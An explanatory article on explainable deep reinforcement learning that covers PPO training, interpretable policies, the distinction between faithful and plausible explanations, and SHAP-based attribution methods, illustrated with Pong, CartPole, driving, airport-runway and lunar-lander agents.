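# Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning: Simple Decision-Makers, Learned Representations and Interpretable Inputs

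## What would it mean to explain a decision of a deep reinforcement-learning agent?

Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to make a trained agent's decisions understandable to people. An agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward; it might play a video game, steer a robot or control traffic lights. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action, and people cannot read the reasons for a decision from its thousands or millions of weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents whose behaviour engineers can neither verify nor predict often go unused in practice. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends an odd route. The detour may be a sensible way to avoid a traffic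 jam, but a driver who gets no reason for it cannot tell whether it is a mistake.

Researchers often propose one of two remedies. The first gives the agent inputs with names and meanings, such as the position of a ball, instead of raw pixels. The second lets a network learn its own summary of what the agent observes and leaves the choice of action to a small model, such as a linear rule or a decision tree. To judge either remedy, it helps to know what the agent computes and what could count as an explanation of it.

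### States, rewards and policies in Pong

The video game Pong is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. Two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and bat a ball back and forth. Whoever misses the ball loses the point, and the first to 21 wins. Suppose an agent controls the right paddle.

At each time step the game is in some state, which consists of the positions of the ball and both paddles and the ball's speed and direction. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less than the full state. A single screenshot shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so agents that play from the screen usually get several successive frames at once. The agent then takes an action (up, down or stay), the game moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 the rest of the time. This arrangement of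 states, actions, transitions and rewards is called a Markov decision process.

Most steps in Pong bring no reward at all, so a good move pays off only later. The agent's goal is therefore to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a point won 60 steps from now adds about 0.55 to the return.

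A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the ball is moving towards the top corner while the paddle is at the bottom, the value is low, "up" has a positive advantage and "down" has a negative one.

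### How PPO trains the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the most popular algorithms for training such a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeats three steps.

PPO first collects experience by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. It can use these steps without waiting for the episode, which is one complete game, to end. In the Atari experiments, eight copies of the game ran in parallel for 128 steps each, which gave 1,024 steps per round.

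PPO then estimates the advantage of every action in this batch. For this it needs a second network, the value network, which estimates $V(s)$. The building block is the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

that is, the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If the value estimate was 0.2 before a move and 0.5 after it, and nobody scored, the surprise is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about 0.3: things went better than expected. The advantage estimate adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

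$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum stops at the end of the collected stretch. The parameter $\lambda$ (0.95 in the Atari experiments) sets how far ahead the estimate extends before it relies on the value network's prediction.

Finally, PPO adjusts the weights of the policy network, written $\theta$, so as to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The danger is that one batch of lucky or unlucky games changes the policy too much. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective:

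$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ stands for the average over the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new weights $\theta$ ($\pi_{\text{new}}$) divided by its probability under the old weights that collected the data ($\pi_{\text{old}}$), so it starts at 1. The "clip" function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2.

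Suppose the old policy moved up with probability 0.5. If the estimated advantage is positive, the objective rises as the probability of "up" increases to 0.6, where the ratio reaches 1.2, and then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 brings no further improvement. If an update has made a bad action more probable, say 0.75, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, and the full penalty pushes the probability back down.

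In the Atari experiments, PPO made three passes over each batch in this way before it collected new data. Limiting the step size greatly improved results on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. In Pong, their agent won by an average of 20.7 points over its last 100 games, close to the maximum of 21. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the same clipped objective as background to its own proposal.

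The two networks have different outputs, which matters for explanation. The policy network returns a probability for each action. If actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, it instead returns the centre and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. The value network returns a single number, the expected return. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the two networks as two sets of parameters that PPO adjusts in the same inner loop. In some implementations the networks share their early layers, and the training objective then also includes the error of the value estimate.

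An analysis of the value network can show why a position looks promising, but not why the paddle moved up, because only the policy network picks the action. Once trained, the agent can play without the value network. The choice of action also involves chance. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and "down" 0.4, the agent will sometimes move down, and strictly speaking one can explain only these probabilities, not why a particular draw came out as "down".

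### Three places to make an agent readable

It is useful to write the agent as two functions, one inside the other:

action = decision-maker(representation(observation))

The observation is what comes in. The representation is the list of numbers that the earlier layers of the network, the encoder, compute from it. The decision-maker turns these numbers into an action or into probabilities of actions. Each of the three offers an opening for someone who wants a more readable agent:

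- The observation can consist of interpretable inputs. For Pong, these might be the ball's height, its distance from the paddle, its vertical and horizontal speed, and the paddle's height.
- The representation can contain quantities that people recognise even when the observation is an image. For instance, one unit might stand for "the ball is approaching".
- The decision-maker can be small and of a familiar form.

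Qing and colleagues report that an earlier survey by Glanois and colleagues divided the problem differently, into the agent's inputs, its model of how the environment changes, and its preferences among actions. PPO learns no model of the environment, so the split into observation, representation and decision-maker fits PPO agents better.

Making one part of an agent interpretable does not automatically make the other parts interpretable. In a typical network that plays from pixels, the last layer is already a linear rule that multiplies each of a few hundred numbers from the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. This decision-maker is simple, but nobody can read its decisions because the numbers it adds up don't correspond to named concepts.

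### Linear policies, decision trees and small networks

Three types of decision-maker come up often. A linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and favors the action with the highest score. A linear rule for Pong could be to move up if (ball height − paddle height) + 3 × (vertical speed of the ball) is greater than zero. In effect, this rule moves the paddle toward the height the ball will have three frames later. With five inputs and three actions, a linear policy has 18 parameters.

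A standard decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input. In Pong, for example, a tree might move the paddle up if the ball is approaching and is above the paddle. Because each test splits the range of only one input, a standard tree can only approximate a slanting boundary, such as the linear rule above, and needs many steps to do so.

A small neural network computes a few intermediate quantities, each by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and then takes weighted sums of those quantities. Its rule for Pong might be to move up if a weighted sum of eight intermediate quantities exceeds zero. The policy network that Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots has two hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards, but with five inputs and three actions it would have 4,739 parameters.

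Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued against calling linear models and trees interpretable and networks opaque by type alone, and proposed more exact terms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. By this standard size matters more than type, so a very large linear model or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. For a tree, the size of the whole model also differs from the amount of calculation behind one decision. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to survey, but any single decision takes only ten comparisons.

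Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. This rules out a tree or linear rule over anonymous features. Even with named inputs, he warns, the weights of a linear model can be fragile because they depend on which other inputs are present. For example, if the Pong rule uses the ball's height one frame earlier instead of its speed, the same rule becomes 4 × (ball height) − 3 × (earlier ball height) − (paddle height). The weight on the ball's height rises from 1 to 4 although the agent's behaviour has not changed, so anyone who reads the weights as degrees of importance will draw different conclusions from the same policy.

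*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no fixed protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted how often people picked the right output of a formula in multiple-choice questions, whereas an earlier experiment measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. Many researchers limit the size of the model instead of testing it on people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of decision trees to ensure that they are simulatable. This is a reasonable precaution, but it does not show that anyone can follow the trees.

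### Local and global, built-in and after the fact

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the paddle moved up in this frame, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. A local explanation may not hold for the rest of the policy, because what drives a network's output in one frame may not drive it in the next. Lipton cautions, for example, that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, which is a heat map of the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive.

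Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some policies are readable by design, such as a small tree that plays the game itself. In other cases, the network keeps playing and a separate method explains it after training, which is called "post-hoc" explanation. For example, one can distil the network into a tree that imitates its actions, or compute an attribution, a score for each input's contribution to the output. The Shapley value is the best-known kind of attribution.

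When a tree controls the paddle, the path from its first question to the action is how the agent arrived at that action. The same tree can also serve as a surrogate, a stand-in that explains a network still in control of the paddle. Milani and colleagues stress that a surrogate is an approximation of the original policy, not the policy itself. They add that an imitator learns only from the situations in the demonstrations and may go wrong in new ones. A surrogate that agrees with the network in 95 of 100 frames may differ from it in exactly the frames someone wants explained.

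Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Some reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable by design and "explainable" for the rest, while others treat the words as synonyms. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) announced the first workshop devoted to interpretable reinforcement learning. Its list of open questions included how the two terms differ and how to measure a policy's interpretability without user studies.

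### True, understandable, useful

Discussions of explanation often fail to distinguish three claims: that the explanation is true of the agent, that a person can understand it, and that a person can use it.

The first is called faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies directly to reinforcement-learning agents. Any spectator of Pong would accept the explanation "The paddle went up because the ball was above it", but it is false if the network was reacting to something else on the screen that happened to move with the ball.

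Lipton cites work by Krening and colleagues, who had one model choose the actions in a game and trained a second model to explain the first model's strategy in words. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its explanations could sound right even if they didn't describe how the first model chose its actions.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, and someone who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. The available tests use the model itself. For a surrogate, one can measure fidelity, the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original. For an attribution, one can erase the inputs that it ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

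Each test relies on an assumption that may be false. Fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if models that make the same decisions also reason in the same way. Two Pong agents could move identically in every recorded game while one tracks the ball and the other tracks something that moves with it, and fidelity scores from those games could not distinguish them. Erasure tests assume that each input contributes independently of the others. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), faithfulness remains an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, whose results may vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

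They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. A small tree that reads named inputs and picks the action itself leaves little to verify, because a reader follows the same steps the agent uses to choose the action. The warning matters more when only part of the agent is readable. A tree on top of a learned encoder accurately describes the last step, but if the unit labelled "ball height" also responds to something else, the explanation as a whole is wrong.

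Whether a person can follow an explanation is a separate question from whether it is true. A printout of all 4,739 weights of the small network would describe the policy perfectly faithfully but help no one understand it. Simulatability concerns the first question, as does what Milani and colleagues call cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation demands.

An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An improvement in people's performance is therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but no evidence that it is true. A true explanation may also be of little use. For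 example, some methods identify the training experiences that most influenced an agent's decision, but Milani and colleagues observe that it is unclear how an engineer should change the training based on that information alone.

### Where the research effort has gone

The most recent large survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and groups them by what they are meant to explain. Some papers appear in more than one group.

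| What the method explains | Works | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| The policy as a whole | 176 | Readable policies (88); readable descriptions of the task, such as its states or rewards (49); summaries of behaviour (29) |
| A single action | 90 | Importance of parts of the observation (54); expected outcomes of the action (31) |
| A sequence of actions | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6) |

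The decision-maker has received the most attention. Of the 88 works on readable policies, 54 learn such a policy directly and 34 build a surrogate for an opaque one. The decision tree is the most common form, with 27 works across the two groups. The figure of 54 somewhat overstates interest in readability, because by Saulières's own account at least a dozen of these works had other aims, such as better performance, and only happened to produce a readable structure. Far fewer works deal with the representation, and only eight convert raw observations into a more readable form, such as a list of the objects in an image.

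Saliency maps are the most common way to explain single actions, with 32 works, even though they apply only to agents that observe images. For agents with named inputs, researchers usually borrow a general-purpose attribution method from work on classifiers, and 13 works use one based on Shapley values. Saulières suspects that the influence of classifier research is also why the field has neglected sequences of actions, since classifiers make isolated decisions.

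Methods are much more common than evidence about their quality. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, 55 (23 per cent) compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning, and the same number test their method in a user study.

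## What do existing explanation methods show about a PPO agent with named inputs?

Each input to a PPO agent with named inputs has a known meaning, such as "ball height" or "speed limit", so an explanation can refer to it directly. The network that turns these inputs into an action is still opaque. Researchers often try to explain it with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), an attribution method based on Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

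### How SHAP divides up an action probability

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way for a group of players to share what they earn together. For a PPO agent, the players are the inputs, and the earnings can be the probability of moving up in one particular state. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(C)$ be the probability of "up" when one knows only the inputs in the set $C$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

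$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The square bracket is the change in the probability when input $i$ is added to the inputs already known. This change depends on which inputs those are, since the ball's height means little without the paddle's height. The formula therefore averages the change over all orders of revealing the inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$. With three inputs, $i$ comes first in two of the six orders, so the change it makes on its own has a weight of one third.

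The contributions always add up to the difference between the output in this state and the average output, $v(\emptyset)$. If a policy moves up with probability 0.5 on average and 0.9 in this state, the Shapley values for "up" sum to 0.4. Each action needs its own set of values. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, an input that adds 0.3 to the probability of "up" must take a total of 0.3 from "down" and "stay".

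The difficulty lies in $v(C)$. A network that expects five numbers cannot run on three. SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background dataset, such as a sample of recorded states:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\pi(\text{up} \mid x_C,\, x'_{\bar{C}})\big]$$

Here $x_C$ stands for the actual values of the known inputs, and $x'_{\bar{C}}$ for the values of the remaining inputs in a randomly drawn background state $x'$. Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, describe how Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary networks, carries this out:

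1. Draw many random sets of inputs to keep.
2. For each set, build a complete input from the kept values and, for the rest, values from the background data.
3. Run the network on this input and record the output.
4. Give each set of size $k$ the weight $\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$.
5. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the output from the list of inputs kept. Its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

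The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With eight inputs, a set of one has a weight of 0.125 and a set of four has a weight of 0.00625. Sampling is necessary because the number of possible sets doubles with each added input, from 256 for eight inputs to more than four billion for 32.

### When two inputs always agree

Step 2 combines values from two different states. This is harmless if the inputs vary independently, but in most games and machines they depend on each other.

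In an invented example, a Pong agent has two inputs, "enemy paddle above mine" ($e$) and "ball above mine" ($b$). The opponent follows the ball so closely that the inputs are always equal, and half the time both are 1. The policy ignores $b$ and moves up with probability 0.9 if $e = 1$ and 0.1 otherwise. At one step, both inputs are 1, the agent moves up, and someone wants to know why.

An explanation method can fill in a missing input by drawing it independently of the known input, as SHAP does, or by drawing it only from states that agree with the known input, which is called conditioning.

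| Inputs known | Probability of "up", independent replacement | Probability of "up", conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $e$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The methods differ only in the third row. With independent replacement, $e$ is still unknown when $b$ is revealed, so the probability stays at 0.5. Under conditioning, $b = 1$ implies $e = 1$, and the probability rises to 0.9. With independent replacement, $e$ adds 0.4 whether it is revealed first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.4 and that of $b$ is 0. Under conditioning, the first input revealed adds 0.4 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages 0.2 over the two orders.

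Both answers are calculated correctly. The first describes what the network does if someone changes one input and leaves the other alone, while the second describes how much each input helps an observer predict the agent's action. An observer who sees only the ball predicts this agent just as well as one who sees only the enemy paddle. An engineer who wants to know what will happen against a different opponent needs the first answer, since the agent will follow that opponent's paddle wherever it goes. Researchers have found this kind of dependence in real Pong agents.

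To give the first answer, SHAP must run the network on inputs that never occur. It can only find that $b$ has no effect by testing a state in which the ball is above and the enemy paddle is below. In the example, we know the output for that state because we know the rule. A real network was never trained on such a state, so its output there could be anything.

Suppose a second agent moves up with probability 0.9 if both inputs are 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. It plays exactly like the first agent because the two inputs always match. But independent replacement gives each input 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0. This correctly reflects a difference between the two networks, but one that exists only in impossible states. Because conditioning avoids those states, it cannot show which of the two inputs a network uses. It gives each input 0.2 for both agents, and also for a third agent that uses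 only the ball input.

### LIME and counterfactual states

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a network's output in one state by fitting a simple surrogate model around that state. It generates variations of the state, runs the network on each, and fits the surrogate, typically a linear rule, giving the closest variations the most weight. The rule's weights show how the output responds to modest changes. SHAP instead compares the state with the average. For example, if the ball is far above the paddle, a policy may move up with probability 0.99 and still do so if the ball drops a little. LIME may then give the ball's height a weight near zero, while SHAP gives it a large contribution because the agent would be much less certain in an average state.

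A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) cites work by Olson and colleagues, who altered images of Atari games to see how the agent's choice changed. With named inputs, such an explanation can be a sentence, such as "the paddle would have stayed where it was if the ball had been ten pixels lower". This is easier to understand than a list of contributions, but correlated inputs cause the same problem. For the first invented agent, changing $e$ alone reverses the action but produces an impossible state. A counterfactual limited to possible states has to change both inputs, so it can't show which one mattered.

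### The action, the predicted value and the outcome

A PPO agent has at least three quantities to explain, compared with a classifier's one output: the probability of the action, the value network's prediction of the return, and the return the agent actually earns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) treats these separately in a framework called SVERL.

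Earlier researchers applied the SHAP software to whichever network they had. Løver and colleagues used it to explain the policy in automatic docking, and Zhang and colleagues used it to explain the state-value function in emergency control of power grids. Beechey and colleagues object that the software replaces inputs independently, although the inputs of most agents are correlated, and that nobody had worked out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts over many steps.

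The second objection is most serious for value functions. One of their examples is a grid two squares wide and three high, in which the agent starts at the bottom and must reach the top row. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 on arrival, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The best move is always north, so an agent that could not see its position would do just as well. Yet the Shapley value of the vertical coordinate in the bottom row is −0.5, because knowing the row lowers the predicted return from an average of 8.5 to 8. This value correctly describes how the coordinate affects the prediction, but not how it affects the agent's behavior or performance.

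The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function predicts 0 in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, including the two squares that show the agent it must block a line or lose. Attributions computed on a PPO agent's value network therefore cannot be used to identify which inputs the agent needs to play well, even though the network estimates how well it will play.

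Attributions computed on the policy concern behaviour, but Beechey and colleagues consider them incomplete. They imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Much of the credit for the left turn should go to the sign, but the sign contributes nothing to the agent's success.

To measure contributions to success, they replace $v(C)$ with the expected return of an agent that lacks some of its inputs. First they work out how the policy would act in state $s$ if it knew only the inputs in $C$:

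$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The policy $\pi_C$ averages the full policy over all states $s'$ that match the known inputs, weighted by how often the agent visits them. The local version, called SVERL-P, uses $\pi_C$ only in the state of interest and the full policy everywhere else, and measures the return that follows. The global version hides the inputs in every state. In the grid where north is always best, SVERL-P correctly gives both coordinates a contribution of zero.

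In a taxi game, the agent must pick up a passenger and drive them to a destination. Before the pick-up, knowing the destination contributed negatively, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination first. In another grid, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but both contributed equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also made the worst action more likely, which would not appear in an analysis of the best action alone.

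Beechey and colleagues calculated all these values exactly, in small domains. The largest game they describe in detail, a version of Minesweeper, had about 175,000 states. Larger tasks would require estimating the distribution of missing inputs for every subset of known ones, which they call "not trivial". They also caution that a Shapley value measures only how much an input contributed. Any explanation of why it contributed is a hypothesis that needs its own test. Because SVERL conditions on the known inputs, it would give $e$ and $b$ equal credit in the invented Pong game, so it is a better measure of how useful information is to an agent than of which inputs the network uses.

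The same three researchers extended the framework in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) describe this extension as unifying the behavioural and predictive perspectives.

### SHAP in cars, airports and landers

Applied studies have mostly used SHAP on the policy or on whatever network recommends the action. Many did not use PPO, but SHAP works the same way whichever algorithm trained the network.

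In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering studied an agent that drives a simulated car and must keep to speed limits while saving energy and avoiding jerky movements. The agent's seven inputs are the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. Its output is a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). They trained the agent with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm whose policy network returns one continuous action instead of probabilities.

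At one point on the test route, the agent accelerated as hard as it could just after the speed limit rose. The current speed limit contributed 1.45 to this action, more than enough to explain it, and the other inputs partly offset that contribution. Elsewhere, a lower limit ahead made the car slow down, and a high current speed made it accelerate less. Liessner and colleagues concluded that SHAP helps to explain the agent because someone who knows about driving can make sense of the contributions. This shows that the explanation is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but not that it is faithful.

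The study also illustrates the problem with correlated inputs. The second of the two upcoming limits appeared to have little influence, but the test route never had two changes of limit within the car's 150-metre view ahead. The distance to the second change therefore stayed at 150 metres, and the second limit always had the same value as the first. The background data came from the same route. An input that never varies gets a SHAP value of zero whatever the network does with it, and two identical inputs raise the same question as $e$ and $b$. The low scores are therefore not evidence that the agent would ignore a second change of limit if one came into view.

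Ebensperger and colleagues at NASA examined an assistant that recommends which runways an airport should use for take-offs and landings. It learned with Conservative Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns action values from records of past decisions, without trying out actions itself. Its 32 inputs include the wind's eastward and northward components, cloud ceiling, visibility, the numbers of arrivals and departures, and 24 yes-or-no inputs for the hour of the day. Its accuracy was 82 per cent in Charlotte, 80 per cent in Dallas/Fort Worth and only 53 per cent in Denver.

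According to SHAP values for 300 test cases, wind was the most important factor at all three airports. Cloud ceiling and visibility came next in Charlotte and Dallas, as aviation experts would expect. In Denver the hour of the day also mattered, which Ebensperger and colleagues attribute to the habits of the local controllers. They may be right, but SHAP values describe the model, and the model is wrong almost half the time, so they are weak evidence about the controllers it learned from.

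Several details make these results harder to interpret than the input names suggest:

- Kernel SHAP treats the 24 inputs for the hour as separate. When it mixes values from two cases, it can create a state in which it is both 3 a.m. and 2 p.m., or no time at all.
- To make the charts readable, the researchers merged related inputs into groups and averaged their SHAP values. Shapley values are meant to be added, so averaging shrinks the contribution of a block of six hours sixfold compared with that of a single input.
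- They also averaged the two wind components into one "wind" value. A strong wind towards the south-east, with a positive eastward and an equally large negative northward component, then looks the same as no wind.
- In the explanations of single cases, it is unclear which runway configuration the model was rejecting or recommending.

To check the SHAP values, Ebensperger and colleagues shuffled each input across the test cases and measured how much the accuracy fell. Wind ranked as the most important input under both methods in Charlotte and Dallas. In Denver, wind ranked first under SHAP, but the hour of the day ranked first under shuffling. They regard the similar results as confirmation that the SHAP values are accurate, but even full agreement would not confirm this, because both methods break up correlated inputs.

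The closest match to a PPO agent with named inputs is in *ReShap*. Qian and colleagues trained agents to land a spacecraft in the simulator Lunar Lander, using PPO, deep Q-network (DQN) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). DQN learns action values and takes the action with the highest one. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO without the clipping. The agent receives eight inputs: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing.

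For the PPO agent, vertical speed had the largest average SHAP value, followed by altitude. This fits the task, since a lander that comes down too fast will crash. But such a ranking averages the size of each input's contributions over many states and discards their direction, so it does not show at what speed the agent fires the main engine, or whether that speed depends on the angle. Two agents with identical rankings could fire the engine at different moments.

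### Attributions that people cannot read

Some researchers have reported that SHAP values were hard to interpret even when the inputs had physical meanings. Liessner and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which Rizzo and colleagues applied SHAP to an agent that controls traffic lights. SHAP gave some insight into the agent's policy, but overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained problems.

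Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, used SHAP on a robot arm that moves a lever, again with an agent trained by DDPG. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) applied it to a small wheeled robot. Many of the agent's decisions made sense, such as turning right when an obstacle was on the left, and vice versa. But the agent also used information in ways that no person could interpret. They suspect that it had overfitted to the map on which they gathered the data, so that it recognised places instead of avoiding obstacles. The SHAP values also varied widely after minor changes in the input, and Remman and Lekkas averaged them over clusters to make them easier to read.

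An attribution may be unreadable because the method produces noise, or because it correctly describes a policy that makes no sense to people. The second would be useful to know, because an agent that has memorised a map will fail in a new building. SHAP values alone do not distinguish the two cases, so one would have to test the robot on another map.

### From attributions to a policy that people can read

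SHAP values are local explanations. Li and colleagues tried to turn many of them into one global rule. Others call their method SILVER (Shapley value-based interpretable policy via explanation regression). It works as follows:

1. Train an agent and record the states it visits.
2. Compute the Shapley values of all inputs in each state. They form a list of numbers, the state's Shapley vector.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, on the assumption that states with similar attributions lead to the same action.
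4. Find boundary points, which lie equally far from the centres of two clusters, and look up the states they came from.
5. Fit a linear function through these states. The agent takes one action on one side of the line and the other action on the other side.

Li and colleagues tested the method on agents trained with PPO, DQN and A2C. In CartPole, an agent must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The four inputs are the cart's position $x$ and speed $\dot{x}$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and rotation speed $\dot{\theta}$. The rule they derived from the PPO agent is to push right if

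$$0.193x + 0.523\dot{x} + \theta + \dot{\theta} > 0.0014$$

and left otherwise. Anyone can see that this makes sense: if the pole leans or falls to the right, the cart moves right to catch it. The rules for all three agents reached the maximum reward of 500 in a test of ten episodes.

This is strong evidence that a simple rule can balance the pole. It is much weaker evidence about the network, because Li and colleagues compared rewards and did not report how often the rule and the network chose the same action. Many rules solve CartPole. The rule above gives equal weight to the pole's angle and its rotation speed, while a linear rule for a PPO agent in *ReShap* weighs the angle 6.5 times as heavily as the speed. Qian and colleagues found that the two methods performed comparably.

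The second test was MountainCar, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain momentum. The rules derived from PPO and A2C did better than the original agents, and the one derived from DQN did slightly worse. All three gave steadier results than the networks. Readers can check rules this simple, and the one printed for PPO would fail in the simulator's standard units. It accelerates the car left if $0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$ is greater than zero. The position $x$ is at most 0.6 and the velocity $\dot{x}$ is at least −0.07, so the expression never exceeds −0.02. The car would always accelerate right and never get up the hill. Either the inputs were on a different scale or the published formula contains an error.

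### More actions and bigger games

With two actions, there is only one boundary to find. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. With this many actions, a state may lie close to several clusters, and its position no longer indicates which action the agent would take. They therefore run the trained policy on each boundary state and label the state with the action the policy returns. As a surrogate for the policy, they then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and converts the sums into probabilities.

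The method finds one boundary point for each pair of actions, which makes 36 points in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. These few states represent everything the agent did in 1,000 episodes. The tree derived from the PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man nevertheless scored slightly higher than the agent. Higher fidelity did not mean better performance. A logistic regression for the same PPO agent chose the same action as the agent in 82.9 per cent of states but scored poorly, while a tree for a DQN agent in Road Runner agreed with the network in only 54.7 per cent of states but outscored it.

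In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues stopped using the boundary points and fit the surrogate to all the states the agent visited, each paired with the action it took. The following table shows how much of the PPO agent's return each surrogate achieved when it played the game in the agent's place.

| Game | Inputs to the surrogate | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
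| Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) | 16 learned features | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner (18 actions) | 16 learned features | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
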